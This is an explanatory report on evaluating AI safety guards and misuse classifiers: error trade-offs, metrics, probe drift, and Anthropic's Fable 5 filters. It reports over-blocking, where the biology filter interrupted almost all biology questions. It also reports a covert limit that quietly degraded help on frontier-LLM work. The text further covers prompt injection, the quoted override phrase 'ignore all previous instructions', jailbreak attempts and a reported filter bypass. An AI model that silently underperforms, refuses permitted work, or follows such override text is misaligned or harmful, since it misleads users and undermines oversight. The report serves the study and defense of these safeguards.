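Errors also vary in severity. A reply that reveals one risky detail is a less serious miss than one that gives complete instructions, and a reply that omits one useful fact is a less serious false alarm than a flat refusal. An evaluator who labels each reply only as safe or unsafe loses these differences. One who keeps them has to decide how bad each degree of error is, which takes more work than choosing a single ratio for weighing false alarms against misses.

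Graders who judge a reply by its content can also recognise a refusal that contains no refusal phrase. When asked how to blow up a house, Kim and Kim's model trained only on explanations replied that this was illegal and dangerous, and suggested professional help. A program that looks for apologies might record this as an answer to a harmful request, but a reader can see that it gives no dangerous help.

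The drawback is that harmful content is harder to judge than refusal. In the audit, one judge put Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance on ToxiGen at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, about ten times as high, while their over-refusal figures for the same model were nearly equal, at 8.61% and 8.71%. The judges disagreed mainly about replies that gave indirect help or surrounded an answer with warnings, and safe-completion training is likely to produce more replies like these. The threshold between harmless and harmful now depends on how much detail the judge accepts, so an evaluator can lower a model's miss rate by choosing a more lenient judge.

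If evaluators graded content only for safety, a chatbot that met every request with vague, harmless advice would also pass, despite being useless, because it would never refuse or give dangerous help. XSTest's labels might not distinguish it from a good chatbot, because they count any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, even if the answer is inaccurate. Evaluators therefore have to grade how helpful each reply is as well as how safe.

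## Guard models ranked by a single score

Many developers back up a chatbot's own refusals with a guard model, a separate model that reads each prompt or reply and labels it safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are free to download. A company choosing among them may consult a leaderboard, which will probably rank them by a single score.

The single score is usually F1. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench from 40 datasets and report its results as F1. IBM's guards took the top places on GuardBench with scores of 85% and 86%, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. Artificial Analysis also made average F1 the headline figure in a comparison it ran with NVIDIA, which makes guard models.

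The case for F1 is that it combines precision and recall, so a guard must catch harmful content without raising too many false alarms to score well. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guards, describes it as "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness". But how many false alarms are too many depends on how bad each one is, and F1 builds in a weighting of false alarms against missed harms that few operators would choose.

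### Two guards with the same F1

Suppose an evaluator tests two guards on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items. Guard A has 95% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate, so it catches 950 harmful items and flags 200 harmless ones. Guard B has 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, so it catches 800 and flags 10. In terms of these counts,

F1 = 2 × catches / (2 × catches + misses + false alarms)

This gives 1,900/2,150 for guard A and 1,600/1,810 for guard B. Both are about 0.884, so a leaderboard would show a tie.

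Suppose a company runs both guards on a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Guard A wrongly flags about 199,800 harmless messages, and guard B about 9,990. Guard A also catches 150 more harmful messages, with about 1,265 extra false alarms for each one. Guard A is therefore the better choice only if missing a harmful message is worse than raising about 1,265 false alarms.

Guard B has the higher accuracy, 89.5% against 87.5% for the other guard. On a balanced test, accuracy weights the two error rates equally, as Youden's J does. Where 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, ranking guards this way means counting a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

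F1 also implies a ratio, but the ratio changes with the score. For a test with T catches, F false alarms and H harmful items, F1 = 2T / (T + F + H), since catches and misses add up to H. Adding one catch and (2 − F1)/F1 false alarms therefore leaves F1 unchanged.

When F1 is 0.884, a miss counts as much as 1.26 false alarms. When F1 is 0.5, it counts as much as 3, and when F1 is 0.1, as much as 19. So the higher a guard's F1, the less a miss counts compared with a false alarm, even though the harm each error does to people hasn't changed.

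These ratios apply to the test set, and F1 depends heavily on how much of it is harmful. In the next table, both guards' recall and false-alarm rates stay fixed and only the base rate changes.

| Share of items that are harmful | F1 of guard A | F1 of guard B |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 7.18% | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.14 |

An evaluator who wanted guard A to win would only need to add harmful items.

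The 7.18% comes from a dataset for Taiwanese users that *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes as having the natural distribution of real conversations. This is doubtful, because 633 of the 1,302 unsafe prompts came from a language model asked to turn harmless prompts into harmful ones, and most of the rest came from a discussion forum. The dataset's source of real chatbot conversations had 21,012 different prompts, of which annotators found 48 to be unsafe, or about 0.2%. The annotators checked only the 930 prompts that automatic screening had flagged, so they may have missed some.

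At the other extreme, *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) tests its own detector of attacks on chatbots with data that is nearly three-quarters attacks. Goehausen and Sousa calculate that a detector that flags everything would get an F1 of 84.44% on this data. An F1 of 85% may therefore be excellent or nearly worthless, depending on the data.

Their results also show that F1 can be of little help in choosing a threshold. They trained five versions of the detector on different parts of the data and, for each version, picked the threshold with the best F1. The thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, but F1 on new data stayed between 98.48% and 98.68%. If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.20 is right when a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.65 is right when a miss is about half as bad.

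Real guards can differ as much as A and B. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, also tests Polyglot-DC2, a guard made by the same team. Its F1 is within one point of Qwen3Guard 4B's on prompts and on replies, in English and in five other languages. On OR-Bench's hard set of harmless prompts, Polyglot-DC2 flags 7.2% and Qwen3Guard flags 82.2%. That set exaggerates over-refusal, and the team was testing its own guard. Even so, the F1 scores don't reflect a difference that large.

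### Opposite errors at the same accuracy

Reporting both error rates shows such differences. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu gave a range of models the same set of about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks and asked them to flag the harmful ones, which made up about half of the set. Most of the models, including the four in this table, were general-purpose chatbots acting as moderators.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
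|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% |

Llama 3.1 8B flagged nearly everything, including a statement by someone who had found coming out to their parents hard but freeing. OLMo 2 7B let most harmful content through, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. A reader could tell from their accuracy figures that both are poor moderators, but not that they fail in opposite ways.

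The other two models are a better test of accuracy as a measure, because their scores are less than a point apart. Qwen 2.5 32B raises about twice as many false alarms as GPT-5.4 mini, but GPT-5.4 mini misses more than twice as much harmful content. A discussion forum with few moderators and a chatbot for children might reasonably choose different models.

Hu also tested four dedicated guards. All four flagged harmless content less often than the general-purpose models did on average, but two missed many of the harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of them and ShieldGemma 9B missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of the items it missed were ones its developers hadn't designed it to catch.

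Whether a model leans toward false alarms or misses can depend on trivial details of the test. The models Hu tested answered "A" to flag an item and "B" to pass it. When Hu swapped the letters for four models on three benchmarks, the balance between the two errors reversed in four of the 12 cases, all involving OLMo or Gemma 2 9B. OLMo's 54% miss rate may therefore be partly due to a bias toward one letter.

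To help operators choose, Hu calculated which general-purpose model would do the least total harm at various base rates and relative weights for misses and false alarms. If 1% of content is harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, OLMo does the least harm. But Hu left out the option of having no filter, which would do even less in this case. For every 100 items, OLMo's errors are as bad as about 15 false alarms, while letting everything through means one miss, which is as bad as 10 false alarms.

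Whatever the base rate and the relative harm of the two kinds of error, either Qwen 2.5 32B or no filter does better than OLMo. On a ROC plot, OLMo lies slightly below the straight line from "flag nothing" to Qwen, so it fails Provost and Fawcett's test. GPT-4.1 mini, which Hu included for reference, also made fewer errors of both kinds than OLMo. The two error rates are therefore more informative than accuracy, but an operator still has to compare each model with using no filter.

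### Is recall the critical metric?

Some evaluators state openly which error they consider worse. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 guards on 79,331 items and ranked them by recall, because "missing harmful content poses greater risk than false positives". Qwen3Guard 4B came first, catching 84% of the harmful items, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS Safeguard caught only 25%. Harsh and colleagues warn that guards like GPT-OSS Safeguard are dangerously conservative, meaning too reluctant to flag content.

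False-alarm rates aren't listed, but they can be calculated from the recall, precision and item counts. Qwen3Guard appears twice in the table because it has a third label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as unsafe or as safe.

| Guard | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" treated as unsafe | 84.0% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 77.3% | 31% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" treated as safe | 46.8% | 7% |
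| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33.3% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard 20B | 24.9% | 7% |

The top-ranked guard flags nearly half of the harmless items. A company that used it on ordinary traffic would block a large share of its customers' messages, or pay people to review them.

A miss is often worse than a false alarm, but that doesn't justify ranking guards by recall alone. Ranking by recall alone is right only if no number of false alarms can outweigh a single miss. A program that flags everything would beat all 14 guards on recall. It would also beat eight of them on F1, with a score of 0.71, because 54.7% of the items are harmful.

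*Omni-UBench* (2026) tests guards on text, images, audio and video, and one of them comes close to this extreme. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored a respectable 80.3 for safety but only 11.7 for over-sensitivity, where higher is better, because it labelled so many harmless queries harmful.

Harsh and colleagues are nevertheless right to prefer Qwen3Guard to GPT-OSS Safeguard on this data. When "controversial" counts as safe, the two guards have almost the same false-alarm rate, but Qwen3Guard catches nearly twice as much harmful content. It also has lower miss and false-alarm rates than ShieldGemma and Llama Guard. These comparisons are a much stronger argument for Qwen3Guard than its first-place ranking, because they hold no matter how bad a miss is.

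Qwen3Guard's first place depends on counting its "controversial" label as unsafe. Harsh and colleagues say it would otherwise have come tenth, but they think the extra recall outweighs the extra false alarms. On their data, counting the label as unsafe adds only about 0.87 false alarms for each additional harmful message caught. If 1 message in 1,000 were harmful and the model's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would add about 1,050 false alarms for each one. Chu and colleagues point out that an operator still needs a policy for handling "controversial" content.

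The labels in the test matter just as much. All the harmless items, and most of the harmful ones, come from a collection of web text that Harsh and colleagues labelled with scores from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. They counted an item as harmful if its highest score was above 0.5. Their figures for other cut-offs imply that Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rate is about 25% with a cut-off of 0.3 and about 58% with 0.7, even though the guard's outputs are the same. Some of its false alarms therefore reflect a difference between its threshold for harm and Perspective API's, much like the disagreements over Douglas's rat livers.

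Harsh and colleagues defend 0.5 partly by claiming that F1 peaks there, but in their results all five leading guards have a higher F1 at 0.4.

A guard can also perform very differently on another test. ShieldGemma 2B caught 45.5% of the harmful items here, with a false-alarm rate of about 12%. On dangerous medical questions, *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that the same guard blocked more than 98% of the harmful ones and only 1.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-OSS Safeguard, which had seemed conservative, flagged 90.5% of OR-Bench's hard set in *Exstill*'s tests. Users supply the written policy it follows, so different policies may explain part of the gap. Calling a guard "conservative" or "oversensitive" therefore means little without naming the content and the policy.

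### What AUROC assumes about costs

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that AUROC implies a judgement about the choice between errors, and a different one for each classifier. Part of AUROC's appeal is that it seems neutral, since it doesn't depend on a threshold and users don't have to supply that judgement themselves. The column that Harsh and colleagues label "ROC-AUC" is a different quantity, the average of recall and the share of harmless items passed at a single threshold.

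AUROC is the guard's average recall when each harmless item's score is used in turn as the threshold. By the cost rule, each threshold on a calibrated score is the best one for some ratio of costs. Averaging over thresholds therefore means averaging over cost ratios, and the guard's own scores determine how much weight each ratio gets.

Suppose one guard gives half of the harmless items a score of 10% and the other half 20%. Used as thresholds, those scores suit operators who think a miss is nine times or four times as bad as a false alarm. A second guard gives harmless items scores of 40% and 50%, which suit operators who think a miss is 1.5 times as bad or equally bad. Comparing the two AUROCs therefore means judging each guard by a different set of values. But how bad a miss is depends on where someone uses the guard, not on which guard is being tested.

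Hand proposed fixing one distribution of cost ratios and using it for every classifier. The result is called the H-measure.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem comes from Hand's assumption that operators always choose the best threshold for their costs. If operators instead use the score of a randomly chosen item as the threshold, whatever their costs, average loss falls linearly as AUROC rises, and the distribution of costs is the same for every classifier.

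According to *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015), other defenders of AUROC objected to Hand's replacement, the H-measure, because they considered his assumed distribution of costs unnatural. The paper adds that a plot of the H-measure has no clear diagonal to show how well guessing would do.

The reply shows that AUROC can be given a consistent meaning. But it describes an operator who picks thresholds at random and ignores the costs, and a company running a guard has no reason to do that. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) give more useful advice. They recommend choosing thresholds in whatever way fits the available information about the conditions of use, then comparing the resulting losses.

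If a company can tolerate only a 1% false-alarm rate, 99% of the width of the ROC plot is irrelevant to it, and both AUROC and the H-measure average over thresholds it would never use. Hand also notes that AUROC can mislead when two ROC curves cross. The guard with the larger area may then be the worse one at a 1% false-alarm rate. Some probes for detecting deception have a high AUROC but low recall at strict false-alarm limits.

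### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) studied whether guards should reason before reaching a verdict, and found crossing curves. They trained Llama 3 8B to detect unsafe text and tested it with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy. At the default threshold, the reasoning version had 76.9% recall and a 15.3% false-alarm rate. When they raised the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 1%, its recall fell to 13.8%, compared with 40.0% without reasoning at the same limit.

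This happens because the model tends to become certain as it reasons, whether or not it is right. In one case, it initially gave a harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe, then 99% by the end of its reasoning. Once enough harmless items score 99%, the operator has to set the threshold even higher to keep false alarms rare, and most harmful items then fall below it too. Without reasoning, the model's mistakes had more moderate scores, so a high threshold could exclude them.

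Prompting a model to output its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked even worse. For one reasoning model, recall at the 1% limit was zero on several datasets. Models output only a few different numbers, so many items tie, and a small change in the threshold flags either a large group of tied items or none.

The effect isn't universal. On CovidQA, which involves checking answers about COVID-19 against source documents, the reasoning model QwQ-32B made few false alarms to begin with. Its recall at the 1% limit was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores from the two methods raised recall to 79.2%, and Chegini and colleagues found that this simple average generally matched or beat the better method.

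The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may reason better. But *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports the same pattern in more recent tests, where the scores of reasoning models still tend to be close to 0 or 1.

Prompt injection gives similar results. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a message or document to make a language model disobey its operator. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, reported each detector's recall at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, alongside the usual summary scores, including macro-F1, which averages the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless prompts.

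DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, had the highest macro-F1 of the detectors on a broad test with unfamiliar prompts, at 0.753. A similar model, RoBERTa, combined with hand-written rules for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", scored 0.750. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the combination caught 45.6% of the attacks, while DeBERTa caught 33.7%. The combination is therefore the better choice for an operator with a strict limit on false alarms, despite its slightly lower macro-F1.

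The type of harmless prompt mattered even more. An off-the-shelf detector from the toolkit LLM Guard did best at the 1% and 5% limits on ordinary injection attacks. When the harmless prompts contained suspicious words such as "ignore" and "system", the same detector caught none of the attacks at 1% and only 0.3% of them at 5%.

Small test sets make these figures less precise than they look. The test with suspicious words had 339 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit allowed three false alarms, and recall depended on the scores of a few unusual prompts. DeBERTa's recall on this test at the 5% limit averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 37 points across three training runs. Another test had only 40 harmless prompts, so the 1% limit allowed no false alarms. Measuring recall at the 1% limit requires thousands of harmless prompts.

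Evaluators can also overstate a guard's recall by choosing the threshold on the same items they use to measure it. *Iris Content Guard* checks for this by choosing thresholds on some conversations and measuring recall on others. At the 5% limit, no guard's recall changed by more than 1.2 points. The error could be larger at 1%, where fewer items determine the threshold.

With enough data, reporting recall at several limits is more informative. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) does this for a guard on 105 harmful requests that a chatbot had answered. The guard matters most for these requests because the chatbot had already refused the others.

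| False-alarm rate on ordinary chats | Recall before further training | Recall after further training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 47% |
| 1% | 24% | 89% |
| 5% | 62% | 96% |
| 10% | 68% | 98% |

Before the extra training, the guard could seem useless or fairly good depending on the limit set on its false-alarm rate. The trained version is better at every limit, so in this case choosing between the two doesn't require weighing missed harms against false alarms. But the limit applies only to ordinary chats. At the threshold that gave the trained version a 1% false-alarm rate on those chats, it flagged 9.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones.

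Vendors rarely make such comparisons easy. Goehausen and Sousa complain that published tests of detectors often leave out the threshold or tune it separately for each dataset. When a competitor had published a false-alarm rate, they adjusted their own detector to the same rate before comparing recall. They had no such rate for some results from one competitor, Lakera, so they assumed 1%. Goehausen and Sousa have an interest in the outcome, but matching the rates is the right method and would have immediately shown the difference between guards A and B.

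### When the model underneath changes

The false-alarm rate at a carefully chosen threshold may still change. Some guards are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. When a developer replaces the model with a new version, the same message produces different activations, so the probe gives it a different score.

Google has used probes to detect misuse of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their research informed the probes in public versions of Gemini, according to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026). Kramár and colleagues evaluated their probes at a single threshold chosen on validation data. Shire and Kim tested what would happen to probes on openly available models if a developer updated the model but left the probe and threshold unchanged. They make no claim about how Google handles updates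 to Gemini.

Each probe was trained on the older version of a model, with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then run on the newer version. False alarms at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At that rate, a company with 999,000 harmless messages would get about 151,000 false alarms instead of the expected 10,000 or so.

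AUROC gave almost no warning. It changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests.

An update to a guard model tends to move all its scores together. AUROC depends only on whether harmful prompts score above harmless ones, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. But if the scores rise and the threshold stays the same, some harmless prompts that used to fall just below the threshold are now flagged.

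Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so it flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the unchanged threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average and flags about 15%.

Shire and Kim found that updates also change how widely the scores spread, which matters because only the highest-scoring harmless prompts reach the threshold. A model of the change that used both the average and the spread came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in about 90% of the 63 cases they set aside to test it.

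The worst case came from an update that a company would be unlikely to make without rechecking its filters. Shire and Kim had trained the probe on the basic version of Mistral 7B, which only continues text, and then moved it to the version trained to follow instructions. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first group, nearly all of which involved this kind of switch. The second group consisted mostly of updates between models that already followed instructions, and the rate changed by a factor of two or more in only three of its nine tests. The groups also differed in their data and in how the models received the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

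One of those three changes was arguably more dangerous than the rise to 15%. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from version 0.1 of Mistral's instruction-following model to version 0.2, the scores fell. False alarms dropped by about 95%, but recall also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. Operators soon notice when there are many false alarms, because users complain and reviewers fall behind, but they may take a drop in alerts as a sign that the filter has improved.

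Shire and Kim's repair reuses the harmless prompts that set the original threshold. The operator runs them through the new model and picks a new threshold that flags 1% of them, which requires no new labels. In the first group of tests, the repair brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

The operator can use the same stored prompts to check whether an update has changed the threshold's false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim estimated the new rate from the average and spread of the prompts' scores. Across many layers of the models in the first group, this check caught about 92% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and flagged about 10% of the others. A rule based on falls in AUROC caught only about 2% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved.

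After resetting the threshold this way, the operator still doesn't know the probe's new recall. In the worst case, the update had raised recall from 39.6% to 79.1% along with the false alarms, and returning to a 1% false-alarm rate would probably lose most of that gain. To measure recall at the new threshold, the operator also needs to keep a set of harmful prompts and run them through the new model. The stored harmless prompts must still resemble what users send, because a threshold that flags 1% of last year's messages may flag a different share of this year's.

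## Anthropic's biology filter for Claude Fable 5

During 2025 and 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, repeatedly changed how readily its misuse classifiers block questions about biology and other dangerous subjects. It gave reasons and figures for most of these changes, so outsiders can follow them. But it published far more about false alarms than about misses, so outsiders can track the false alarms much better.

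### From 44% to 0.05%

The filters grew out of a method called *Constitutional Classifiers*. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model wrote example requests and replies for each topic, and the team trained two classifiers on them. One reads what the user sends, and the other reads Claude's reply as Claude writes it and can stop it midway.

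Their prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they built it to be as hard to defeat as possible. They offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single way past the filters that works for nearly every forbidden question. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by the team's estimate, and none found one. But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which was too much for a commercial product.

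For the next version, Sharma and colleagues first capped the false alarms, as in the Neyman-Pearson approach, and then looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks in a test set. The filters could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and no more than 5 points on OR-Bench.

With these filters, 4.4% of the test attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without them. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, adds that this increase was not statistically significant.

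The 0.38% figure applies only to a filter for chemical weapons. When the team used the same methods with the prototype's broader rules, the false-alarm rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. The chemical weapons filter also made more mistakes on chemistry questions. It blocked an extra 3.4% of ordinary chat questions about chemistry, and 26.05%, nearly 70 times the overall rate, of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Sharma and colleagues thought the classifiers didn't understand difficult chemistry well enough, and found that larger ones generally made fewer of these mistakes.

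In a public trial in February 2025, one entrant found a universal jailbreak for the looser system. No one had found one in the prototype's trial, but the two trials used different rules, questions and participants, so their results don't show how much less secure the looser system was.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described the next generation in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in which a probe that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. They tested it throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, running it on real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside the live system without affecting users. It flagged 0.05% of the queries.

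Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries", an 87% drop from 0.38%. Both statements need correcting. The 0.05% is a share of all queries, including any harmful ones that the filter rightly caught. This matters little for the rate, because almost all queries are harmless, but it leaves unknown what share of the flagged queries were harmful. The 87% figure compares a share of queries with an increase in the refusal rate measured on conversations, for filters with different rules. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the older type of system flagged 0.073% of production queries, which makes the drop about 32%. Two intermediate designs flagged fewer than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

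The team preferred the final design because it was by far the cheapest to run and because testers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 on the previous design. These counts are too small to show much about whether the final design is better. If it were no better, testers would still have found at most one weakness about 48% of the time. A month of real traffic is much stronger evidence of how often the filter interrupts people than one discovered weakness is of how often it fails.

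### Blocking almost all biology

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use, but adds filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). When a filter flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

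On earlier models, the biology filter covered only a narrow set of questions about weapons. Anthropic was "no longer certain" that this narrow filter was enough, so with Fable 5 it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. It worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with dangerous research, and that models had become much better at real scientific work. Mythos 5, for instance, was better than specialised models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. People need that skill to design gene therapies, and might also need it to design a dangerous virus.

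In 2025 Anthropic's researchers had capped false alarms and then caught as many attacks as they could. For Fable 5's biology filter, the company instead aimed to catch almost everything and accepted whatever false alarms resulted. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published two months later, explains that Anthropic knew legitimate users would be frustrated, but that misuse of the model in biology "could potentially be catastrophic".

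Across all topics, the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes tests by the evaluation company Vals AI in which the rate was close to 100% for people with biology questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how the over-blocking became a running joke. One user quipped that Fable still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Others complained that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

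Weighing errors by the harm they do supports blocking on slight suspicion when a miss could be catastrophic. Suppose that one session in a million is a serious attempt to make a biological weapon, and that the filter interrupts 50,000 harmless sessions for each attempt it catches. If each interruption wastes five minutes, the total is about 4,200 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. Most people would think catching the attempt was well worth that time.

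But Anthropic was choosing between a broad filter and the old, narrow one, so the broad filter's benefit is the number of extra attempts it catches. If the old filter would have caught the same attempt, the extra interruptions achieved nothing. Anthropic gave no estimate of that number, so outsiders can't calculate the false alarms per extra catch, although they can for the message filter, where the figure is 271.

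Anthropic could also have delayed the release, but it says that waiting for a better filter would have held Fable 5 back by weeks or months. Biologists whose requests went to Opus 4.8 lost little compared with a delay, because it was already the best Claude model open to them, and people in other fields gained a better one. This is a good argument for launching with a crude filter, but it weakens the longer the filter stays. The original biology filter was in use for about forty days, not counting the part of June when Fable 5 was offline.

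### Hidden and visible safeguards

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users were not supposed to notice. According to its system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic had added measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about "frontier LLM development", such as designing the systems that train the most advanced language models.

The day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden capability limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

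Anthropic's explanation, which Willison also reproduces, concerned the balance between the two errors. People can probe a visible safeguard because they learn something from each notice about where the boundary lies. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly and ship it quickly, with "very few false positives". In terms of the ROC curve, showing users the filter's verdict helps attackers adapt, which lowers recall at any given threshold. The operator then has to build a better filter or lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

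Anthropic decided that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Counting false alarms would not have led it to that conclusion, because a hidden false alarm does more damage than a visible one. Users who see a notice can rephrase the question, use another company's model or complain, but users who get worse help without being told may rely on it. They also can't report a mistake they don't know about, so a company that hides its safeguard loses much of the evidence it would need to show that false alarms are rare.

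In this case, even the harm was open to dispute. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, but says its motives may be partly competitive. To the extent that they are competitive, a miss harms Anthropic's business rather than the public.

### The safety margin and the August retraining

On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's cybersecurity filter and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the failure was minor because weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over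 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

If Anthropic was right about the danger, accepting these extra false alarms prevented little harm to the public. But the company had gone nearly three weeks without its best models because of the miss. An operator that sets its own threshold will count losses like that as well as harm to others.

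The same announcement describes a "safety margin", which means that Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests it believes are probably harmless, because a few of them may not be. This is a low threshold for blocking, which is justified under the cost rule if a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Anthropic says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, to miss fewer harmful requests.

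In August Anthropic retrained the biology filter. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and produced new training data from the new rules. People could then ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach them biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, by then to the newer Opus 5, and the filter kept a smaller safety margin around those topics. In Anthropic's tests, the change reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%.

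That figure also suggests that most of the original filter's flags were false alarms. Suppose it had flagged 1,000 biology requests. The retrained filter would flag about 150 from the same traffic. If it still caught everything Anthropic wanted to catch, then at least about 850 of the original flags were false alarms by the company's own standard, and the filter's precision at launch was at most about 15%. Otherwise, some of those 850 were requests the filter should have caught and now lets through.

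The cybersecurity filter changed again on September 1, with the release of Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people using its programming tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them.

### What the percentages are shares of

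Anthropic's figures of 44%, 0.05%, 5% and an 85% reduction count different things, so they can't be read as successive changes in a single false-alarm rate.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, prototype | About 44% | Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Early 2025, later version | 0.38 points | Rise in refusals in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, chemical weapons rules only |
| December 2025 | 0.05% | All queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
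| June 2026 | Under 5% | Fable 5 sessions with any fallback, on any topic |
| August 2026 | About 85% lower | Biology fallbacks |
| September 2026 | About 60% lower | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |

A session contains many queries, so the share of sessions a filter interrupts is larger than the share of queries it flags. If each session has 20 queries and the filter flags each one independently, a filter that flags 0.05% of queries interrupts about 1% of sessions, and one that interrupts 5% of sessions flags about 0.26% of queries. On those assumptions, Fable 5's filters were up to five times as intrusive as the December 2025 filter. Dividing 5% by 0.05% would give a misleading factor of 100, because the first figure is a share of sessions and the second is a share of queries.

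Averages over all users also hide how unevenly interruptions are distributed. If 2% of users are biologists and a filter blocks all of their requests and no one else's, the company can truthfully report that it blocks, on average, 2% of a user's requests.

Another problem is that readers don't know the starting numbers behind the percentage reductions. An 85% fall in biology fallbacks would reduce all fallbacks by about 43% if biology accounted for half of them, but by only about 9% if it accounted for a tenth. A programmer whose work doesn't involve biology would notice no change.

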